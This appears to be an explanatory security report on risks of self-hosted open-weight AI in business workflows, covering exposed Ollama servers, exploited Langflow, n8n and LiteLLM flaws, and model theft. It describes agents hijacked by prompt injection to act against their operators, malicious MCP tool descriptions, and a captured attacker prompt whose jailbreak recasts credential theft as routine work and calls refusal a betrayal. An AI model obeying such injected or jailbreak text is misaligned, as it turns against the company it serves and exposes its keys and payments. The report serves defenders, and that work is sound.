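# Security risks of weakly protected open-source AI in automated business workflows

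## What an automated AI workflow consists of and where protection is missing

An automated AI workflow is a business process in which a language model processes incoming material, selects a response and carries it out through other software. Companies use such workflows to sort support tickets, answer customers and book invoices. Many companies build them from freely downloadable parts and run them on their own machines, so they are largely responsible for securing the whole workflow themselves.

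Most of these workflows contain an agent, a model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, usually over several steps. A chatbot's error is a bad answer, but an agent may already have sent an email based on its error before anyone notices. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to exploit.

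### Open-weight, open-source and customised models

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reserves the term "open source" for models whose source code is public, and notes that some models, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot, are both open-weight and open source. Businesses often use "open-source AI" for either kind. The weights matter more for a workflow because a company that has them can run the model without its maker.

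A customised model is one that its user or a third party has changed. They may have trained it further on new examples (fine-tuning), compressed it to run on a smaller machine, or given it a new prompt template, which arranges instructions and content into the model's input.

A self-hosted model runs on machines the company owns or rents, so the company has to secure it. An open-weight model doesn't have to be self-hosted, because a company can buy access to it from a provider, as it would with a closed model. A company can also self-host every other part of a workflow and call a closed model over the internet.

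### The path of one invoice

Suppliers of a fictional plumbing parts distributor email their invoices to its accounts address. An agent built on an open-weight model reads each email, extracts the invoice number, the amount and the supplier's bank account, and checks them against a database of suppliers and orders. It can also update the payment details in a supplier's record and send replies. It cannot make payments itself, but every Friday the accounting system pays approved invoices into whatever account is in the supplier's record.

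The workflow's input is the email and its attached PDF. Anyone who knows the email address can write to it, which exposes the workflow to prompt injection, where text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

A workflow builder, a visual tool such as Langflow, Flowise or n8n, picks up the email. An employee has used it to draw the process as a chain of boxes: fetch the mail, prompt the model, look up the supplier, reply. Some builders also offer boxes that run code.

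From there the request goes to a model gateway, a program such as LiteLLM that routes requests to several model providers and holds the keys to each. The distributor uses one because its own model performs poorly on bad scans, so the gateway sends those to a hosted model. Ordinary invoices go to the inference server, commonly Ollama, vLLM or SGLang, which loads a model and answers requests to it. The model files, mainly the weights and the prompt template, usually come from a public hub such as Hugging Face.

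The model returns only text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a supplier's record, the surrounding software carries out the request through a connector. Many connectors are MCP servers, which offer tools or data to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. For each tool, the server provides a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of required inputs, and the model chooses among the tools. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, that the model treats these descriptions as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer it.

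The path ends at the business systems, which in this example are the supplier database, the mail server and the accounting system. They send their responses back to the model, which may call another tool before it replies to the supplier. Real installations often combine or omit parts. For example, a small firm's builder may connect directly to the inference server, without a gateway.

### Which credentials each part holds

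At most of these hand-overs, one program has to show another that it is allowed to make the request. It does this with a password, a token or an API key (a secret string that a program presents in place of a password). The distributor's workflow stores these credentials in the following places.

| Part | Credentials |
|---|---|
| Incoming content | None by design, though people do email passwords and bank details |
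| Workflow builder | Saved logins for the mailbox, the database and the accounting system; a key to the gateway |
| Model gateway | A key for every hosted model in use; a master key that controls the gateway itself |
| Inference server | The key that callers must present, if anyone set one; the cloud permissions of its machine |
| Model files | None, but whoever can overwrite them can replace the model |
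| Tools and connectors | A database login that can change supplier records; permission to send mail as the accounts department |
| Business systems | Their own user accounts, and the records and bank details to which the other credentials lead |

The builder and the gateway stand out as security risks. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, explains that a LiteLLM gateway can hold keys for every model provider it routes to, may have permissions in the cloud account of the company using it, and may connect to that company's internal services through MCP servers. An attacker can gain all of this access by breaking into the gateway once.

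### Five gaps that make a workflow lightly protected

A workflow is weakly protected if it has at least one of five gaps: no authentication, unsafe default settings, excessive permissions, late patching or no monitoring. An administrator can check for each without knowing how language models work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, warns against all five and makes dozens of other recommendations.

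A component lacks authentication if it accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. Sending it a request from a machine that holds no credentials tests for this. Wiz lists Ollama, Langflow and Flowise among the many AI tools that ship without a login. Wiz sells software that finds such servers, so it has a reason to stress the point, but anyone can check the claim by installing the tools. The missing login may do no harm on a developer's laptop, but on a server with a public address it lets anyone on the internet use the program.

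Default settings are unsafe when a protection still has the value that shipped with the software, or when a risky convenience feature stays switched on. For example, Wiz recorded attackers presenting LiteLLM's default master key to gateways whose operators had never changed it.

Permissions are excessive when a part can do more than its task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The distributor's agent has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It reads supplier records all day and has permanent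 permission to change bank accounts, though it rarely needs to.

Patching is late when a company keeps running software with a flaw that already has a fix. This can be checked using two public lists. The CVE list gives each publicly disclosed software flaw an identifier, and the KEV list, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, records flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In LiteLLM, for example, a function for testing new MCP servers ran any command contained in a request. This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, allowed remote code execution, which means an attacker could run programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. CISA added it to KEV in June 2026.

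Even finding outdated copies of AI software takes work. A scanner normally compares the installed version number with the range of versions that a CVE covers, but AI projects often number their releases irregularly, as Yang and colleagues explain. The inference program llama.cpp counts builds, so a version may read b7824, while other projects publish development snapshots or a "latest" label whose contents keep changing. A scanner that expects orderly numbers may stop with an error or wrongly report that the software is not vulnerable. Yang and colleagues publish a free scanner that addresses this problem.

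A workflow lacks monitoring if nobody would notice misuse. Monitoring an agent has to cover the tools it calls and the records it changes, as well as logins and network traffic. In the procurement scenario, the attacker acts under the agent's identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. Monitoring also requires an inventory of AI services, which some companies lack. In a 2025 survey by Wiz, 87% of respondents said they used AI services, and 25% did not know which ones were running in their environment.

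Closing all five gaps would reduce what an attacker could gain by hijacking the distributor's agent, but it would not make the agent immune. Hijacking is a successful prompt injection that makes an agent act for an outsider against its operator or user. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, contrasts a tightly confined agent, in which an injection does limited harm, with one that can reach the file system and stored credentials, where the same text could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes. The joint government guidance goes further and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out changing the account into which a supplier is paid.

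### What a hosted service takes over

A company that does not want to run the model itself can buy a finished AI product or build its own application on a hosted model it pays to access. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for everything from the model to the safety systems and the governance of plug-ins. On its Azure AI platform, Microsoft secures the underlying service and shares responsibility with the customer for the model's design, tuning and integration. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* gives the general rule that the provider of a hosted platform is responsible for the operating system and runtime environment, while the customer is responsible for its application code, configuration, access controls and data.

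If the distributor replaced only its inference server with a hosted model, the provider would require a key with every request, choose the server's settings, install its patches and monitor the service for abuse. The distributor would still have to put a login on its workflow builder, change the gateway's default key, patch both programs and review what the agent does in the supplier database. The agent would keep the same permission to change bank details. Of the five gaps, a hosted model does least about excessive permissions. It closes the other four only for the model service itself.

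A provider's monitoring for abuse restrains customers with bad intentions, but it does not alert an honest customer that a forged invoice has just changed a supplier's record. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had misused its closed model Claude. This kind of oversight is harder once people run a model on their own hardware. Whether hosted models are safer overall is a separate question that depends partly on how well each model resists manipulation.

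Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products, to move to a hosted platform only where those fall short, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science, security, privacy and ethics. Microsoft sells hosted services and benefits from this advice, but the advice is fair about the workload, since a company that self-hosts takes on every duty in the previous paragraphs.

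### Why companies self-host, and how many do

Low cost is one attraction of open-weight models. Vercel, whose gateway routes requests from business applications to AI laboratories, found in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that these models cost about a seventh as much as the leading closed ones per token, the fragment of text by which providers bill. Those prices are for hosted access. A company that runs the model itself pays for machines and staff instead, so its savings depend on how heavily it uses them.

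Where data is kept can matter more than price. Open weights let users run a model without sharing data with third parties, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in its report on open models, and the distributor may prefer to keep its suppliers' bank details on its own servers. The marketing chief of the cloud company Vultr made the same case in Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?*, where he predicted that open models would handle the sensitive core of the work, a fifth of the total, and frontier services the rest.

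Companies also want to adapt models to their own material. The distributor could fine-tune its model on several thousand old invoices and keep that exact version for years. *Beyond Public Models*, a commentary by the analyst firm Constellation Research, adds that open weights reduce dependence on any single provider.

Demand for these models grew quickly in 2026. On Vercel's gateway, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and 36% in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that roughly one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran at least one such model in production in June. Vercel counts four laboratories that serve their own open models, so its figures measure hosted use by one gateway's customers and are weak evidence of how common self-hosting is.

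Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on self-hosting, using configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments throughout 2025. At least 90% of the environments ran some self-hosted AI software, 81% used AI services managed by a provider, 63% hosted a model themselves, and at least 57% had deployed self-hosted agent technology. Wiz's web page for the report applies the 90% figure to models, but the report itself applies it to software, a much wider category.

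Not all self-hosting was deliberate. Of the organisations with self-hosted models, 68% had received at least some of them inside other companies' software, and 18% had received them only that way. That last group is about 11% of all organisations in the data. Some of them may not know that they run a model, in which case they can hardly patch or monitor it.

Wiz calls its percentages lower bounds for the environments it observed and warns against reading them as worldwide adoption rates. Cloud data also misses servers on a company's own premises, and the report treats "organisations" and "cloud environments" as the same unit. More importantly, the figures show only that software is present, not how many installations read outside email or can change a payment record, as the distributor's can, or how many have any of the five gaps. The survey does measure internet exposure for MCP servers,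 which appeared in 80% of environments. In 5% of those environments, at least one MCP server faced the internet.

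## Model servers that anyone on the internet can use

An inference server usually starts out accepting requests only from programs on the same machine. By default, Ollama accepts requests at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, according to its *FAQ*. This is inconvenient when a company runs the model on one machine and the workflow builder on another, as the plumbing parts distributor might. An employee may then change the address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept requests from any network the machine is connected to. This lets the builder reach the model, but it also lets in anyone on the internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall.

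Ollama ships without a login, and changing the setting does not add one. According to Ollama's documentation, if a program sends an API key, the server accepts it without checking it. To require a login, a company has to put another program in front of the server. The FAQ's short instructions for publishing the server through a proxy or a tunnelling service do not include a login.

### What a stranger can do with an open server

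The simplest abuse is to send prompts and let the owner pay for the electricity or the rented machine. An owner who has signed in to Ollama's cloud service may lose more, because the server adds the owner's login to any request for a cloud model.

A stranger can also change what is on the server. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the security newsletter insecurestack, explains that one request without credentials lists every installed model. Other requests download new models, delete existing ones, or create a model with a system prompt (instructions that precede each conversation) of the caller's choosing. In the newsletter's test on a private server, the server deleted a model without requiring a password. In the distributor's case, a stranger could delete the invoice model and create another under the same name with different instructions. Ollama can also upload models to other servers,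 so the stranger could probably copy the distributor's fine-tuned model first.

Company documents are harder to reach. Many businesses connect a model to a search tool that finds relevant passages in their files and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* warns that a stranger could ask such a system for a project roadmap or for the API keys mentioned in its code. This works if the stranger can reach the application that does the searching, but an Ollama server on its own receives the passages only in other people's prompts, so a new prompt from outside would not retrieve them. SentinelLABS found servers that paired a chat model with an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching. That pairing suggests there is a document search nearby, but it doesn't show that outsiders can use it.

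### How many servers are open, and for how long

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, carried out the most detailed survey of open Ollama servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Most hosts did not stay visible for long, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and together accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The host total may overstate the number of machines, since home connections often change address and a scan can count the same computer again.

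Many of the hosts probably have nothing to do with a business. By one classification, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. By another, 32% were with the largest cloud companies and 32% were on telecom or residential networks. The researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Insecurestack reports the same difficulty with servers in the European Union, because from outside, a student's side project looks the same as a server that processes customer data for a bank.

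The hosts varied much less in what they ran. Meta's Llama models were the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, and 48% of hosts used the same compression format. SentinelLABS argues that a flaw in how these compressed models process certain text could therefore affect a large share of the servers at once, though it reports no such flaw. It also found at least 201 hosts with standard prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety guardrails.

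### What "tool-calling capabilities" means

In the survey, over 48% of hosts advertised tool-calling capabilities. SentinelLABS takes this to mean that these hosts can run code and act on external systems, and it rates those that require no login as the most severe risk it found.

Ollama's documentation does not support that reading. *Show model details* defines capabilities as a list of features the model supports, which can also include vision. The list does not show which tools the owner has connected. *Tool calling* explains that the program calling the model lists the available tools in each request and runs whichever one the model selects. According to a developer's note on Hugging Face, Ollama detects tool support by looking for references to tools in a model's prompt template.

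The 48% is therefore the share of hosts that had a model that supports tool calling, a feature a popular model may have whether or not the host's owner uses it. A stranger who prompts the distributor's Ollama server gets no access to the supplier database, because the login is stored in the workflow builder. SentinelLABS's warning that attackers could use these tools to send malicious traffic from household connections is weaker for the same reason, since the tools are normally run by the software that calls the model.

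However, a model that can use tools is useful to attackers even if its owner has never connected it to anything, because they can supply their own tools. On 19 March 2026, Zenity Labs recorded someone connecting to an Ollama server and sending it the full toolset of HexStrike AI, which lets an agent operate more than 150 hacking tools.

### How far default settings explain missing logins

Intruder, which sells software for finding exposed systems, scanned several kinds of AI software in 2026. Its engineer Benjamin Marr writes in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that the company searched the public logs of website security certificates for names beginning with "ai" or "llm", and for names associated with popular AI tools. This produced just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services. The method misses servers that have only a numerical address, as many home machines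 do, so it favours organisations that gave their server a domain name.

The scan covered Ollama, the workflow builders Langflow and Flowise, and Open WebUI, a chat interface for self-hosted models.

| Software | Exposed to the internet | Usable without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | over 5,200 | 1,652 | about 31% |
| Langflow | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3.5% |
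| Open WebUI | over 12,000 | 24 | about 0.2% |

Marr blames insecure defaults. He read the source code of some of the projects and found that many give a new user full control of the application without asking for a password. But defaults cannot explain the whole table. Wiz lists Ollama, Langflow and Flowise as all shipping without a login, yet the share for Ollama is about nine times that for Flowise. The effort of adding a login may matter as much, since an Ollama operator has to install a second program to get one. A missing login page is also easy to notice in the other three products, which people open in a browser, whereas Ollama is mostly used by other programs. These explanations remain guesses, because Marr does not compare the four products' defaults.

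The Ollama share is probably too low as well. Intruder sent "Hello" to servers that had listed a model, and counted only those that answered. The servers that did not answer were already partly open, since they listed their models to a stranger, and they may have been overloaded or unable to load the model.

One open Flowise installation exposed the complete workflows of a company that supplies chatbots to other businesses, and a list of its saved credentials. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but a visitor could have used the tools that relied on them. Marr also counted 518 models that forwarded requests to well-known commercial models at the owner's expense. That count may be too high if he identified the models by name, because Ollama's documentation suggests giving a local model a name such as "claude-3-5-sonnet" when a program expects that name.

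### Why published totals run from 1,100 to 300,000

The lowest total comes from Cisco, which found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers in 2025. It used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, so it counted only the servers that Shodan had indexed and recognised. A search in April 2026 that the newsletter insecurestack describes as the same one returned over 25,000. Part of the increase is probably a real rise in exposed servers and part comes from improvements in Shodan, but the newsletter does not separate the two.

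SentinelLABS's count of 175,108 is much higher because it includes every host seen at any time in 293 days. The 7.23 million observations from that period average about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each host roughly once a day, that average would agree well with Shodan's 25,000 and make 25,000 a reasonable estimate of how many servers are open at one time. Intruder searched only for certain names, so its total is lower.

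Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives the highest total, about 300,000, without explaining how the company arrived at it. Cyera sells data security software and published the number to show the importance of a flaw it had discovered. Its claim that Ollama accepts requests from every network by default contradicts Ollama's FAQ.

All these totals count servers that a stranger can reach, many of which do little work. Cisco sent a simple test question to its 1,139 servers, and 214 (18.8%) answered. The others also needed no login but had no model running. Marr's comparison of Cisco's 18% with his own 31% doesn't support his conclusion that the problem is growing, because Cisco's total includes servers without a model and Marr tested only servers that listed one.

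insecurestack found that between 8% and 12% of a sample of 254 European servers had a model in memory at any given moment. By default, Ollama removes a model from memory after five idle minutes, so many more of these servers may be in use over a day.

### How attackers steal the use of a model

Security researchers use the term "LLMjacking" for stealing access to someone else's model. The thief may use an open server or a stolen API key. Either way, the owner pays, and the thief stays anonymous and avoids the account bans a commercial provider would impose.

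Much of the evidence comes from honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes what the security company Symantec captured in the summer of 2026 with a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. An attacker's program contacted the decoy as if it were a real model and sent its entire working prompt. The prompt contained instructions to scan for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and came with about 74 tools.

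The prompt also contained a jailbreak, a request meant to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. One part described reading configuration files and API keys as ordinary development work. Another told the model that it was a companion devoted to the operator and that any refusal would be a betrayal. The operators included the jailbreak to make commercial models cooperate, which suggests they also expected to find gateways connected to paid accounts.

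A day later, a request from a different address asked the model to decode a script that installs mining software, apparently on servers for home cameras. Symantec's decoy ran neither request, so the captured requests show what the attackers had built and wanted to do, but not whether they ever broke into anything with a stolen model. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, most of which were attempts to find models or exposed configuration files, or to use stolen keys.

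GreyNoise, which sells information about internet attacks, had recorded the same kind of searching in an earlier study using decoy Ollama servers. It logged 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. It calls them all attack sessions, but 80,469 came from two internet addresses over eleven days. Whoever controlled those addresses tried more than 73 model names with harmless messages, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states, to see which models would answer. GreyNoise believes a professional attacker was looking for badly configured gateways to commercial models, because both addresses had long been used to exploit software flaws.

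GreyNoise also described a campaign that tried to make servers connect to addresses the sender controlled, and attributed it to security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws. The total of 91,403 is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers, though it does show that one determined operator can test a very large number of servers.

Searching at this scale is easy because many servers accept requests in the same format. Cisco found that 89% of the servers it detected used the request addresses that OpenAI established, so one scanning program can find many kinds of AI software. Techzine reports that attempts to exploit a server begin within hours after it appears in Shodan or Censys results.

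### Flaws in the server software

An attacker may gain more by exploiting a bug in a server's software than by using its model. Messages pass through an Ollama server's memory, and CVE-2026-7482, a flaw that Cyera disclosed in May 2026, let strangers read parts of that memory. Marr thought that open Ollama servers posed no immediate risk to private conversations, because Ollama does not store messages, but the flaw makes this less reassuring.

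Ollama can build a model from a file that a caller uploads. The file specifies how much data it contains, and versions before 0.17.1 did not check this against the file's actual size. If the specified size was too large, the server kept reading into neighbouring memory and saved its contents as part of the new model. An attacker could then use Ollama's ordinary upload function to send that model to their own server, completing the attack in three requests without a password.

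The memory could contain API keys, system prompts and the conversations of other people using the server at the time. *Ollama Vulnerability* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes a Cyera researcher who warns that the memory could also hold tool results if an agent sent them through Ollama. The distributor's server could have leaked a supplier's bank details this way, even though it has no login for the supplier database.

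Neither Cyera nor The Hacker News names a victim. Cyera describes every exposed server as vulnerable, but Ollama had released later versions by the time of the disclosure, and nobody has published a count of the servers still running an old version at that point.

In November 2026, an intruder used a flaw in the inference server SGLang to break into NEAR AI, which sells access to models running on its own servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder ran programs on one inference server and moved from there to other systems. The intruder downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, in some cases with details of their plans and balances. The intruder also took the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents, and the logs exposed two customers' API keys.

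On 8 November the intruder could also have read requests as the server processed them, including requests in NEAR AI's confidential mode. This mode uses special hardware to stop the machine's operator from reading a customer's data. It offered no protection here because the intruder's code was running inside the protected area. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had read stored private conversations or uploaded files. It revoked the exposed keys, replaced its other credentials and fixed the flaw on all its servers. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the company also paused access to its cloud service while it investigated.

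NEAR AI has not published the flaw's CVE number. It says it reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests that no official fix existed and that prompt patching would not have prevented the breach. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, has described several other SGLang flaws from 2026 that let attackers run code remotely without logging in. It also says that one SGLang component with a known flaw accepts connections from every network by default, so an operator could expose it without changing any setting.

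Much of what the intruder took came from outside the inference server. The users' details came from a system behind a private chat feature that NEAR AI had already deprecated, and the 18 agents belonged to an old installation outside the protected hardware.

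## Workflow builders and gateways that hold a company's keys

An attacker who breaks into a workflow builder or model gateway usually gets passwords and keys to other systems, in addition to the free use of a model that an open inference server would give them. Attackers targeted these programs throughout 2026, most visibly Langflow and LiteLLM.

### Why attackers prefer them to the model

An intruder who copies the supplier database login from the distributor's workflow builder can change a supplier's bank account directly, without forging an invoice or manipulating the model. The gateway's keys give less direct access to payments, but they work from any computer until someone revokes them.

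Both programs also run code and call tools by design. Langflow users can write new workflow components in Python. A LiteLLM administrator can write a filter that the gateway applies to prompts, or add an MCP server by giving the gateway a command that starts it. Because a workflow builder already runs code that its users supply, a missing permission check may be all an attacker needs to run programs on it. On an ordinary web server, the attacker would have to find a bug that makes the server treat data as code.

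Many workflow builders are on the public internet on purpose. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a study by the security company VulnCheck, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026) point out that Langflow offers a shareable "playground" where outsiders can try a workflow without an API key. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular, quoted in The Stack (2026), says that teams often put Langflow, Flowise or n8n on a public address to demonstrate a prototype, and that nobody then takes charge of patching it.

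Credentials also collect in places where nobody meant to store them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes an October attack on the company that makes LiteLLM. The company ran its own gateway, which was open to the internet and logged model responses. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub login token in a response, so a gateway's logs can contain these tokens. The company believes intruders took its engineers' tokens from the logs and used them to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM. It suspects they got into the gateway through a recently patched flaw, but has not confirmed this.

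### From one web request to a cloud account

In *NATS-as-C2*, Clark (2026) follows one attacker from a first web request to a company-style cloud account. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which sells intrusion-detection software.

The attack, which Sysdig identified on 5 May 2026, began at 04:13 UTC and first targeted other AI software. For nearly five hours, the attacker tried to make an LMDeploy inference server connect to addresses they chose, and probed a LiteLLM gateway for its master key and administrator pages. At 09:09, they moved on to a Langflow server.

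At 09:12 they exploited CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that lets anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. Their code copied the server's environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Operators often store passwords and keys in these variables, and this server's included a key to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account.

At 09:21, twelve minutes after first contacting the Langflow server, the attacker used the key to ask AWS which account it belonged to, and AWS accepted it. They could now work in the cloud account without going through Langflow, so patching Langflow would not have shut them out. They explored the account's storage, servers, costs and permissions until 13:39. They also tried to run models through Bedrock, Amazon's hosted model service, though Clark does not say whether any model responded.

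At 14:03 the attacker came back to the Langflow server and spent about half an hour trying to add it to a network of hijacked machines. They installed a program called KeyHunter, which searches code-sharing sites such as CodePen for keys that developers have pasted there and tests whether they work. One version of the program crashed, and the other could not report back at first because the attacker's control server gave each hijacked machine very narrow permissions. The attacker also tried to escape from the container, the isolated environment in which Langflow was running, by exploiting known Linux flaws.

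Sysdig runs decoy Langflow servers, and Clark does not say whether this server was one of them. If it was, the AWS account was probably a decoy too, and no company lost anything.

### Langflow's exploited flaws

Before 2026, researchers knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited, according to Reiter and colleagues. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had listed eleven more, and another followed at the end of the month. The table gives six of the thirteen in order of disclosure. Most of its dates come from Reiter and colleagues, with others from Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), Field Effect's *Langflow vulnerability chain under active exploitation* (2026) and GCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026). A date of first exploitation that begins with "by" is the day VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited, so the first attack may have been earlier.

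| Flaw | Cause | Login needed | Disclosed | First known exploitation | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | The code checker ran code from anyone | No | 7 April 2025 | By 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow accepted browser requests sent by other websites | Not by the attacker, but a logged-in user must open a malicious page | December 2025 | By 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
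| CVE-2026-0768 | The code checker ran a caller's text without proper validation | No | 9 January 2026 | 29 August 2026 | Not listed as of 29 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | The code checker accepted an unsafe setting from the caller | No | January 2026 | By 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | The function for public workflows ran code supplied by the caller | No | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
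| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login gave anyone an administrator's token, which opened the code checker | No | 2 July 2026 | By 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |

Four of the six flaws involve the code checker, a function that tests whether a user's Python code is valid and can run some of it in the process. Langflow's developers fixed CVE-2025-3248 in version 1.3.0, but CVE-2026-0768 affected releases up to 1.4.2 and CVE-2026-9198 those up to 1.10.0. The developers seem to have closed successive routes into the function without stopping it from running a caller's code on the server.

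CVE-2026-9198 also shows why a login requirement can fail. Field Effect explains that one Langflow address gave an administrator's token to anyone who asked for it, and the code checker then accepted that token as proof of permission.

A company that patched only flaws in CISA's KEV catalog would have been months late on at least two. CISA added CVE-2026-0770 more than five months after VulnCheck listed it as exploited, and CVE-2025-34291 almost four months after. VulnCheck sells its own exploitation data and gains from this comparison, but anyone can check the dates. Once CISA lists a flaw, it now gives agencies much less time to deal with it. In 2025, it gave US federal agencies three weeks for CVE-2025-3248. According to stack.watch's *Langflow RCE via exec_globals Untrusted Control Sphere Inclusion*, the deadline for CVE-2026-0770 was 24 July 2026, three days after the listing.

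Attackers don't always favor the flaw with the highest severity score. Sysdig watched one operator attack the same Langflow server through both CVE-2026-33017, which let them run code, and CVE-2026-55255, which gives one customer of a shared installation access to another's workflows. The second flaw had the higher score, 9.9 against 9.3, but Sysdig reports that the operator sent only two requests through it and put sustained effort into the first.

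### How attackers exploited CVE-2026-33017 in 20 hours

CVE-2026-33017 is a vulnerability in the Langflow function that lets visitors run public workflows, which by design requires no login. The function also accepted a workflow definition from the visitor, and Langflow ran any Python code in that definition on the server without isolating it.

Langflow's developers published an advisory on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attempt to exploit the flaw to 16:04 the next day, when GitHub held no public exploit code. The attackers did not need any because the advisory named the vulnerable address and explained how code inside a workflow definition reached the server, and the attack took a single web request.

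The first attempts came from four internet addresses, which sent the same test within 35 minutes of one another. The requests were made with Nuclei, a free scanning tool, but its public collection had no test for this flaw, so somebody had written one privately. The test only confirmed that a server would run code. Just under five hours after the first attempt, a more capable attacker copied a server's environment variables, then searched the server for databases and settings files.

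Sysdig saw attackers exploit the flaw from six IP addresses in the first 48 hours. It thinks the first four probably belonged to one operator and the other two to another. All the servers they attacked were decoys that Sysdig had set up within hours of the advisory. Someone may have attacked a real server sooner, so the first attack came at most 20 hours after the advisory. By Sysdig's figures, organisations typically take about 20 days to install a patch.

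The Langflow flaw CVE-2026-0768 had been public for nearly eight months before its first known exploitation, and no public exploit code existed for it, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. Attacks then multiplied quickly, and VulnCheck's decoys in the UK had recorded more than 360 attempts by 31 August, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026). The attackers searched for OpenAI and AWS keys and Langflow's own secret key.

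### What intruders do with a Langflow server

Reiter and colleagues followed two intruders on decoys that ran real, vulnerable copies of Langflow. The first got in on 20 May 2026 and over the next ten days installed remote-control software and a program that collected credentials in about 20 seconds. The second entered another decoy in April through a year-old vulnerability, CVE-2025-3248. This intruder mined cryptocurrency, switched off the system's audit log and, in late June, used the machine to scan for more victims.

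VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three Langflow flaws on decoy machines it had left vulnerable. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many companies attackers broke into. Akamai, which sells protection against web attacks, found attackers using CVE-2025-3248 to add Langflow servers to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that flood websites with traffic. Those attackers wanted the servers and their internet connections and had no particular interest in the AI.

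CVE-2026-33497 let a stranger read any file that Langflow could open, including the secret key it uses to sign login tokens. Someone who has stolen that key can forge a login, and updating Langflow does not always prevent this. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that 275 internet addresses tried to exploit the flaw in the second half of August 2026, and advises companies to replace the key as well as upgrade.

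### Serious flaws in n8n and Flowise

n8n had a similar flaw. In January 2026 Cyera, the company that later disclosed the Ollama memory leak, published CVE-2026-21858, which received the maximum severity score of 10. Some n8n workflows begin with a web form that accepts files. A stranger could send such a form a false description of an upload and make n8n read files from its own disk instead. Those files included the user database and the key that protects logins, which together let the stranger pose as an administrator and run commands. The developers had already fixed the flaw in version 1.121.0, released in November 2025.

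The worst known Flowise flaw, CVE-2025-59528, also scored 10. The Flowise box that connects a workflow to an MCP server ran the text of its connection settings as code. Version 3.0.6 fixed this in September 2025.

### Flaws in LiteLLM

In the Wiz study *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) tested roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet. Nearly 300 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no key. This access lets a stranger run models at the owner's expense. To find out whether it allowed more, the researchers used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source code for places where a caller's input might run as a program.

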